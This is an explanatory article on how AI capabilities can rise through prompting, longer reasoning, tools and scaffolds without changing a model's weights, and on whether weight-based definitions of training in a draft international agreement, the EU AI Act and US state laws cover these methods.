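# Capability gains without changing a model's weights, and what they mean for defining regulated AI training

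## Weights, and what can be changed without touching them

AI systems such as ChatGPT run on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Developers set the weights by training the network on large amounts of data. After training, people can still improve the system without changing its weights by writing a better prompt, letting the model reason for longer, connecting it to a search engine or building better software around it. These techniques are frozen-weight methods.

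The distinction matters for law because some proposals to regulate advanced AI set limits on training and define it as a process that changes weights, which leaves out frozen-weight methods. These methods are important in current AI development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent improvements have come increasingly from further training after the first large run and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Of those two growing sources, only further training necessarily changes weights.

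### How training sets the weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. In training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The basic training task for a language model is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 300 billion tokens. Nobody entered facts about geography by hand, and whatever GPT-3 can produce about the High Plains of the United States comes from its weights.

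This first long run, pre-training, produces a base model. Developers then refine it by changing the weights again, either through fine-tuning on smaller, chosen datasets or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

### How a trained model produces text

A trained model generates text one token at a time. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the process. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, then software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call this inference, and the weights stay fixed throughout. The machine caches intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text at every step. For a text of 8,192 tokens on LLaMA 2 13B, the cache takes up 6.7 GB,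 compared with 26 GB for the weights. The cache is specific to that text, and deleting it doesn't change the weights.

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. The software also draws tokens at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. These two features of the loop explain most of what follows.

Training and inference also take different amounts of computation, usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the same textbook, gives a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token of training text, and inference about 2 per weight for every token processed. Training uses the extra 4 to work backwards through the network and find how each weight should change. For GPT-3, that gives a training compute of roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, while an answer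 of 1,000 tokens needs an inference compute of 3.5 × 10¹⁴. The training run therefore used about as much computation as 900 million such answers. A user who multiplies the computation behind one answer by a hundred still uses very little compared with the training run, but a company that does this for all its customers uses a substantial amount.

Training compute and inference compute can substitute for each other to some extent, as Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), before reasoning models existed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives a later comparison. On one test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens at inference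 to match models trained with ten times more compute. This substitution works only within certain compute budgets.

### One question, seven methods

Some questions can't be answered from a single document. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions from crowd workers who looked at pairs of Wikipedia passages. Most of the questions require both passages. One asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. The article on the orogeny names the area, the High Plains, and a second article gives the elevation of the High Plains as around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

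In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote out this question and its solution by hand in several formats. They used these as demonstrations for PaLM-540B, a Google model whose weights they did not change in their main experiments. Four of the seven methods below appear more or less directly in their prompts.

Prompting with examples is the simplest method. The user puts a few solved questions before a new one, and the model continues the pattern. Brown and colleagues made the method famous with GPT-3, in a setting where "no weight updates are allowed". They contrasted it with fine-tuning, which updates the weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples added. If the Colorado question comes last in such a prompt, the examples show what a short answer looks like but contain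 nothing about Colorado.

With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers, either because the examples contain such reasoning or because the prompt asks for it. In the handwritten demonstration, the solver first states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains, then that the High Plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet, then the answer. Once the model has written "High Plains", those words are part of its input, and the second step can start from them. Both facts still have to come from the weights, which is the method's weakness. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of wrong answers by hand and found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of them.

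A user can also run the same prompt many times and keep one answer. Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per question and took the most common final answer, which helps if the sound chains agree and the mistaken ones reach different answers. Other selection rules use a test the answer must pass, a second model that rates the candidates, or the probability the model gave to each one.

Tools let a model's output trigger actions outside the model. The *ReAct* set-up had three commands: search for an article, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. When the model writes a search command, a program runs the search and pastes the first five sentences of the article into the model's input. In the demonstration, a search for the orogeny returns a definition, and a lookup of "eastern sector" returns the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" then returns a note that the name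 covers two different regions, and a narrower search returns the elevations. The weights no longer need to contain either fact, but the model still has to write the right commands.

In retrieval, a program searches a store of documents without a command from the model, usually with the user's question as the query, and places what it finds in the input. Yang and colleagues built a version of this into their benchmark, where software picks eight paragraphs that share words with the question and mixes them with the two that hold the answer. A single search may not be enough for the Colorado question. The question does not contain the words "High Plains", so a search on its wording may well find the first article and miss the second.

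Persistent memory carries text from one task to the next. A system that had trouble with the ambiguous search could save a note that the American region has its own article under a longer title. In a new conversation a week later, software would put that note into the input, saving the model a step. Reflexion, a 2023 system that *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an early case, stores written feedback on failed attempts for use in later ones. The system as a whole then behaves differently, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

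A scaffold is the software that sets the prompts, tools, memory and order of steps. Much work from 2026, including *Self-Harness*, calls it a harness. In *ReAct*, one scaffold rule gives the search procedure seven steps on a HotpotQA question, then switches to the majority vote over chains of thought if search has found no answer. Another rule switches from the vote to search when no answer wins half the votes. Both rules are ordinary code. A scaffold can also ask the model to check its own answer, or split the Colorado question in two and give each half to a separate copy of the model.

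The scores on HotpotQA, all from the same frozen PaLM-540B, were as follows.

| What Yao and colleagues put around the model | Answers matching exactly (%) |
|---|---|
| Solved examples only | 28.7 |
| Examples with chain of thought | 29.4 |
| 21 chains of thought, majority answer | 33.4 |
| Search commands, no written reasoning | 25.7 |
| Search commands with written reasoning | 27.4 |
| Majority vote first, search if the vote is split | 34.2 |
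| Search first, majority vote if search runs out of steps | 35.1 |

The model did slightly worse with search alone than with plain examples. Most of the improvement came from the majority vote, which involves no search, and combining the vote with search added at most another 1.7 points. On a second benchmark, which asks whether a claim is true, search with reasoning beat a single chain of thought by 60.9% to 56.3%. The model is old and the search tool was deliberately crude, so these figures are a poor guide to what tools add today. But they show that a frozen-weight method can fail to help, and that its value depends on the task and the rest of the setup. Systems trained specifically for HotpotQA scored 67.5% at the time, nearly double the best prompted result.

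### Counting success over several attempts

The same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so researchers report two scores. Pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming tasks that its model, Codex, solves in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If these three tasks were a complete test, Codex's pass@1, its average chance of solving a task in one attempt, would be about 36%. With 100 independent attempts at each task, it would almost certainly solve the first two at least once and would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of solving the third, so its pass@100 would be about 80%. The model is the same in both cases, and nearly all of the rise comes from the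 second and third tasks, which it could already solve occasionally.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per task, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random handful of k attempts would contain no success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. They then average over tasks. For a task with 50 correct attempts out of 200, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pass@1 is 0.25 and the formula puts pass@10 at 0.948.

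On the full set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a user still has to find the correct one, so the score is best read as an upper limit on what selection could achieve. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the official tests to select an answer, and 44.5% when they instead chose the attempt to which the model had given the highest average probability per token. The Colorado question also has no such tests, since a program can't check an elevation range by running it.

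### Cases that mix training with use

Reasoning models are the most important mixed case. A developer trains such a model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without showing it examples of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these models need more compute both in training, to learn to reason well, and in use, to do the reasoning. The habit of reasoning is stored in the weights, but a developer or user can change a setting to let the model reason for longer without any more training. When a newer reasoning model outscores an older model, the difference therefore mixes the effects of training and longer reasoning. Only comparing the same model at different settings isolates the gain that comes without changing the weights.

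Tools and retrieval have the same ambiguity. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques and estimates the one-time fine-tuning each required, as a share of the original training compute. Prompting with examples, chain of thought and agent scaffolds needed none. Toolformer, a model that calls a calculator, a search engine and other tools, needed about 0.1%. WebGPT, which answers questions with a web browser, needed about 0.01%, and one form of retrieval needed up to 3.3%. This fine-tuning is small, but it changes weights. The paper groups all these techniques as "post-training enhancements", so its results for the whole group are weaker evidence about frozen-weight methods than a quick reading suggests.

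Choosing among a model's answers can also involve training. One technique in the survey uses a verifier, a model trained to rate candidate solutions, and takes about 0.05% of the original compute. A developer can train the verifier without changing the weights of the model that writes the answers.

Transcripts produced by frozen-weight methods can also be used as training data. Yao and colleagues took 3,000 transcripts in which their prompted system had reached the right answer and fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on them. The fine-tuned 62-billion-weight model then outperformed every prompting method they tested on the frozen 540-billion-weight model.

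## What weight-based definitions of training cover and leave out

A weight-based legal definition counts only changes to a model's weights as training. The fullest example is a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist yet.

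### The draft agreement's definitions and limits

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This covers a very wide range of methods. Gradient-based methods, the usual kind, adjust weights to reduce error, while "other search" would also include a program that changes weights at random and keeps the changes that score better. The listed examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a system practises against itself.

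The definition covers only processes that optimise parameters, which Article II describes as specifications of how information propagates through a neural network, such as weights. A program that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the best one is also a search method, but it optimises text. Similarly, large-scale searches over training settings, one of the listed examples, count only if they "update parameters". Some developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, to work alongside them. This probably counts as training, because the adapter's weights also govern how information passes through the network.

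A separate definition covers "methods used to create frontier models", including model architectures, data curation and training algorithms. It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". Prompting is the only example given, but tools, retrieval, persistent memory and scaffolds also leave the parameters unchanged, so they are excluded too.

Article IV then bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training usually means training that follows pre-training, but the draft agreement extends the term to any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A developer planning a larger run within these limits must first hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing,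 on site, and the developer may use only whitelisted techniques.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer could still train GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but only with approval. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Those models would stay legal to run. Many have public weights, so a treaty can't realistically stop people from using them, and the limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to prevent large modifications to them.

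The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has another version of the treaty. Article IV of that version has the same three numbers but a looser approval process. If the international authority doesn't reply within 30 days, it is treated as having consented, unless it asks for more time.

### Two versions of the research restrictions

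Limits on compute would not hold capabilities constant for long, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. Article VIII therefore also restricts research. Its wording differs between the two versions, and the difference affects whether anyone may research frozen-weight methods.

On the companion site, *Article VIII* restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models, as defined in Article II", if they would improve capabilities or the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". The site's *Article II* has the same exclusion for prompting, so the exclusion applies here too. "Use" therefore covers training research that makes models more efficient to run, such as work on a new architecture, but not better inference software, as the word alone might suggest. Research on prompts or scaffolds would also fall outside the clause. Another clause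 restricts research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Applying it to a scaffold that does its planning in conventional code would be a stretch, since such a system still depends on a machine-learned model, though an official might try.

The paper's version of Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Its list of such research begins with improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required. This item does not use the term defined in Article II, so that definition's exclusion for prompting does not directly apply. The list does not mention scaffolds, but it is introduced with the word "includes", so it is not exhaustive. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover advances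 in the algorithms used for pre-training, post-training and inference. On that view, a coalition could prohibit work on a new way of searching through a model's answers, even though the weights never change.

Under the website's wording, researchers working on frozen-weight methods are fairly clearly exempt, while under the paper's wording, officials would decide whether they are. A research-controls division of the coalition's technical body would interpret the categories and could propose changes to them. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the boundary of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The paper exempts research on specific applications that does not advance general capabilities, so a scaffold for reading medical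 scans should be exempt.

In their commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues also recognise that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on some critical test, and they want the technical body to watch for this. The article lets that body require tests of models made through declared training within the limits. It does not clearly cover a model that predates the agreement and has not been trained since, so the monitoring as drafted could miss some of the models they are worried about.

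### Could Article I reach a scaffold?

Article I more generally prohibits parties from developing or deploying superintelligence "by any means", and from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance" towards it "as described in this Agreement".

The first part clearly covers scaffolds that turn a model into a superintelligence. Article II defines AI as a computational system, a term broad enough to include a model together with the software around it. It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A developer who reached that level by putting a scaffold around a frozen model would break the agreement without doing any training.

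Short of that point, the answer depends on the words "as described in this Agreement". On a narrow reading, they refer to the specific rules in the later articles. Article II supports this reading because it leaves the scope of dangerous AI activities to be defined in Articles IV to IX. It also presumes that a developer is aiming at superintelligence only when the work is unauthorised and violates the limits in Article IV, and a scaffold can't violate those limits. A broader reading would start from the purpose of the ban. Nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues wrote the clause to keep people from reaching it by accident. The scope of dangerous activities may also grow as the coalition applies the agreement.

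The narrow reading seems better for ordinary scaffolds, because it gives the qualifying words some effect, while the broad one would make the careful exclusion of prompting nearly pointless. The disagreement could still have serious consequences, because Article XII allows a state to take "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, on credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of Article I or several other articles. A government that held the broad reading might treat a rival's large scaffold programme as such an attempt. The Executive Council would review the action, but possibly only afterwards.

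### A developer with a frozen model

Suppose a company used 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model with 100 billion weights and finished before the agreement took effect. The company may keep the model. The table shows what it could do next under the paper's version of the agreement.

| The company's plan | Position under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Rewrite prompts, allow longer reasoning, add tools, retrieval or memory | Free, with no report or approval |
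| Run a thousand copies at once | Allowed, in most cases only in a monitored facility |
| Search automatically over prompts and scaffolds | Not training, but possibly restricted research |
| Fine-tune with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Fine-tune with 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Fine-tune with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
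| Pre-train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs American and Chinese approval |
| Use the frozen model to invent much better training methods | Restricted research |
| Build a system that meets the definition of superintelligence | Banned by any means |

The rules on chips apply to the thousand copies. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must sit in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory. The cache for a thousand texts of 8,192 tokens would take 6,700 GB, more than five times the limit, even for LLaMA 2 13B, a much smaller model than the company's. Inside a declared facility, inspectors check that the chips are not doing prohibited work such as large-scale training. They may restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much more bandwidth than inference does.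 If they can't verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off. But Scher and colleagues intend existing services to continue, and these rules don't limit how many copies the company may run or how long each one may reason.

Scaffold search is the least settled case. It automatically tries out and selects prompts, code or agent designs around a frozen model. A company would not need to report the search as a training run, however much compute the search used. If the company tuned a scaffold for one customer's accounting software, the exemption for specific applications would probably apply. If it found a general procedure that made any large model much better at any task, officials could reasonably ask whether the work had materially advanced towards superintelligence.

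The "ban" also leaves the company considerable room to change the weights. At about 6 FLOP per weight per token, 10²² FLOP is enough to fine-tune this model on about 17 billion tokens without approval. With approval, the company could use up to about 170 billion tokens, over half the size of GPT-3's entire training text. The limits also apply to each run, and the draft agreement has no express rule for adding up successive runs, so a company could try to divide a large fine-tuning job into many small ones, each just below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would presumably call this evasion, but a rule on cumulative compute would give them a clearer basis for doing so.

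### The same methods under European law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption brings extra duties for the model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what counts toward that total. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

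The guidelines use two measures of training compute. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the total includes only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so this definition is strictly weight-based. To decide whether a model qualifies as one with systemic risk, providers should as a general rule count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Act refers to methods used before deployment and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

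Under this second measure, some inference counts as training compute. A provider that uses a model to write private training data must count the compute for every sample, even those it throws away. In the European Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own successful transcripts, as Yao and colleagues did, would also have to count the compute for the failed ones, unless the data was publicly accessible. The draft agreement has no equivalent rule.

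Inference that never feeds back into the weights is harder to classify. Ordinary use after deployment does not count, because the Act refers to methods applied before deployment. The guidelines also exclude evaluations that do not enhance capabilities, and experiments that improve a model only through lessons learnt by humans. The last exclusion seems to cover an engineer who tries fifty prompts and learns which one works. It fits an automated scaffold search before release less well, because no human has to learn anything. A regulator could argue that the compute used in the search contributed to capabilities, and the provider could answer that the search improved the system but did not change the model. The guidelines do not settle this, though every example they give of compute to be included ends in a change to weights.

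The European Commission may also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission strongly advises providers who contest their classification to submit information such as expected tool use and context length (how much text the model can take in at once). Providers of models in the category must assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout the model's life, including while people are using it. A capability gain that leaves the weights unchanged and adds nothing to the compute total can therefore still matter to a European regulator.

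According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A note by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes the underlying test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure as an indication of such a change. A scaffold uses no training compute, and even the light fine-tuning in the survey by Davidson and colleagues never used more than 3.3% of the original compute. Someone who built a very effective scaffold around another company's model would therefore almost certainly stay below the one-third threshold.

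### California and New York

American state laws use similar triggers. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, traces how terms for general-purpose models spread between Europe and the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the term "foundation model", and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses "frontier model".

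Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Methods that leave the weights unchanged very probably do not count towards the threshold, because it concerns compute used to train the model, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of training. However, "other material modifications" is vague enough that someone could argue it includes scaffolds. If these methods do not count, a developer could improve a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations by adding tools and longer reasoning, and it would remain below the threshold.

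California's legislature had earlier passed a bill that explicitly addressed software around a model. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used training compute to decide which models it covered, but it extended its duties to derivatives of those models, including copies "combined with other software". A developer that put a covered model inside a scaffold would have had to consider the harm the combination could do, even if the weights were unchanged. The bill would still not have applied to a scaffold around a model too small to be covered.

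## The case for regulating only changes to weights

Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building more capable AI models while letting people keep using existing ones. A weight-based definition suits that aim because creating a new model requires a training run. Its supporters also think that governments can check compliance with a rule about training, and that a rule about use would be much harder to check and more intrusive.

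### Why training is easier to regulate than use

Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption, and intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict.

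Millions of people write prompts, and a better prompt needs no special hardware and almost no extra computation. To enforce a rule against improving models this way, an inspector would have to read what people type and judge whether the new wording had made the model more capable. Scher and colleagues expect controls on inference to require "more invasive measures" than controls on training, and they consider it morally undesirable to monitor consumer computers. By contrast, a restriction on training leaves people free to use powerful chips for physics simulations, graphics or running existing models, as MIRI's *Summary* of its team's 2026 conference papers points out.

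A limit on training can also be set in a convenient unit, the number of operations, which a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can compare with the chips available. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier verification paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Prompts have no comparable unit, since a single sentence may help a model more than ten pages would. A rule on prompting would have to rely on tests of the resulting system, and MIRI warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

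Because the proxy is imperfect, the limits need a safety margin. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats the amount of compute that would be dangerous as fundamentally uncertain. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, to leave a buffer against better algorithms. That buffer could also absorb gains from prompting or longer reasoning, if those gains are small enough.

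### What an inspector can check

Scher and colleagues' central argument in the commentary on the draft agreement is that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. From outside the data centre, a model helping with that research looks much like one helping with homework, so an inspector has to read and understand the text to tell them apart. AI companies already monitor use this way, for instance to catch people trying to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive.

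Checking for training requires much less judgement. A data centre can log its work, and inspectors can rerun a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust. If a logged input and the declared weights produce the logged output, the chips were running the declared model. An online post, *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination*, describes an even more direct check. A small component next to the chip would compute a fingerprint of every set of weights sent to the chip. A few thousand different fingerprints would suggest that the weights were fixed, and a huge number would suggest that someone was updating them. The method is imperfect, as the post acknowledges, but it would test for almost exactly what a weight-based rule prohibits.

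The most developed way to check whether chips are training a model is to measure the traffic between them. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different pieces of text at the same time. After each step, the copies must share their calculations of how every weight should change. In inference, each copy answers its own users and doesn't need to communicate with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate this traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each group of chips must send and receive about 1.34 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to users needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less.

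Sarbakysh and Moskvin then measured the difference on two connected machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training an 8-billion-weight model produced about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between the machines. Answering questions with a 70-billion-weight model produced about 10 kilobytes per second, again about 100,000 times less. They propose limiting this traffic to 1 megabyte per second. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded it, so inspectors would need to make an exception for loading.

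They also tried to get around their own limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which machines work separately and share results only occasionally, in this case every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. A hard limit of 1 megabyte per second without an alarm would only have delayed a run of this size, since transferring 100 gigabytes at that rate takes about 28 hours.

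The experiment was small, and the monitoring software ran on machines that the inspected party controls, so that party could easily falsify the readings. More fundamentally, the traffic gap may not exist for all training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that reinforcement learning is mostly inference, with a small amount of conventional training. LoRA, which trains an adapter instead of all the weights, also needs less communication. The bandwidth argument is therefore strong for pre-training but unproven for some of the later training that the agreement also limits.

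*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more pessimistic. It predicts that training will hardly slow unless governments also have reliable proof of what chips have computed and stored, frequent wipes of their memory, and very accurate recomputation of their outputs. These objections don't show that use would be easier to police, because an inspector who can't tell reinforcement learning from inference will find it even harder to tell an improved prompt from an ordinary one.

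### The reply on inference scaling

A rule can be easy to check and still fail to limit what it's meant to limit. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that developers could get around limits on training compute by spending more compute on inference. MIRI published a reply in August 2026, in the post on inference scaling on its Technical Governance Team's website. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote the post during a fellowship with the team, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's view.

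Ruiloba Portilla first examines how much longer reasoning improves performance. He collected public results on four benchmarks, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, difficult expert questions and reasoning over long documents. He grouped the runs into bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with more tokens, but by less and less, and eventually levelled off. If that pattern holds, a developer can't improve a model indefinitely by having it reason for longer.

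Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by training compute. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results required both high training compute and many tokens. To reach 70% on the science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens, and models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a model with one order of magnitude less training compute needs one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute to match performance.

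At this exchange rate, replacing a large amount of training compute requires much more inference. Ord worries that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. If the rate stayed constant over that range, the smaller model would need roughly 4,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla argues that the rate does not stay constant, because the gains from inference level off and further improvement then requires more training.

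The third step concerns the type of task. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute and scored higher on every benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model benefited more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks. But he concludes that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks". His comparison suggests the opposite for the smaller model, which is the one a training limit would leave available.

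Finally, he grouped models into half-year periods to look for changes over time. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and they could usually use more tokens before their scores peaked. Returns diminished in every period, and the gain per token showed no consistent trend. He concludes that limits on training compute remain useful but should allow for the jump in capability that longer reasoning can produce.

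This is reasonable evidence against unlimited gains from longer reasoning, but weaker evidence about where the gains stop. The ten best runs in each band can come from different models, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean that any single model stopped improving. Scores also can't exceed 100%, which flattens any curve near the top of an easy test. Models with more training compute may also have had better data and algorithms, except in the comparison of the two OpenAI models. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the data is limited, that it focuses on science and problems with checkable answers, and that the training compute estimates for most closed models are uncertain. He also leaves out the method of sampling many answers and keeping one.

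Ruiloba Portilla is more cautious about a second route that Ord describes. A developer could let a model reason at length, train a similar-sized model on the results, and repeat the process with the improved model. The cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of benchmarks has been falling by a factor of about 73 per year, so good training data is becoming much cheaper to produce. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers are running this loop, but he thinks the conditions for it are in place. A weight-based definition covers the training half of each cycle, but a run within the compute limit may produce a much better model than one would expect from its operation count.

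### The factual claims behind the view

The case for leaving frozen-weight methods unregulated depends on claims about all such methods, but the reply tests only longer reasoning. One claim is that the gains are bounded, so a model with fixed weights eventually stops improving however much people spend on running it or redesigning the software around it (its scaffold). If new scaffolds kept producing large gains from the same older model, that would be evidence against this claim.

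The case also depends on the gains being smaller on hard tasks. A small model that improves a lot at routine customer service is not much of a threat to a treaty on superintelligence, but one that improves as much on long research projects would be. Finally, supporters claim that the gains depend on the underlying model. If weak models benefit less from good tools and memory than strong ones do, a limit on training also limits what people can later achieve by building around a model. If good tools and memory let weak models catch up, the limit controls much less than it appears to.

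### When use alone becomes dangerous

Scher and colleagues defend a weight-based rule only in some circumstances. They write that governments must control both training and inference if someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. They say the same of a model that can substantially automate AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for the limits on hardware. They therefore want an agreement before such models exist.

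In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence substantially closer. Developers have since released stronger models, so anyone who relies on this argument today must reassess that judgement. Scher and colleagues expected the problem to grow with delay, and warned that it might eventually become impossible to check whether chips are used only for permitted purposes.

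A sudden improvement in method could also undermine the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which at least gives governments time to lower the limits. But some advances are sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues regard a future innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning as "a major risk to the agreement and its verification", partly because it might come with little warning. They see the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in 2024 as an early sign of such a shift.

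Controls on inference would be most practical where few organisations hold the weights. According to MIRI's summary of the verification paper, monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, but possibly feasible if the weights are secure in a small number of data centres. Governments lose that option once a developer makes the weights public. This strengthens the argument for acting at the training stage, and means that a late agreement could not fully make up for the delay.

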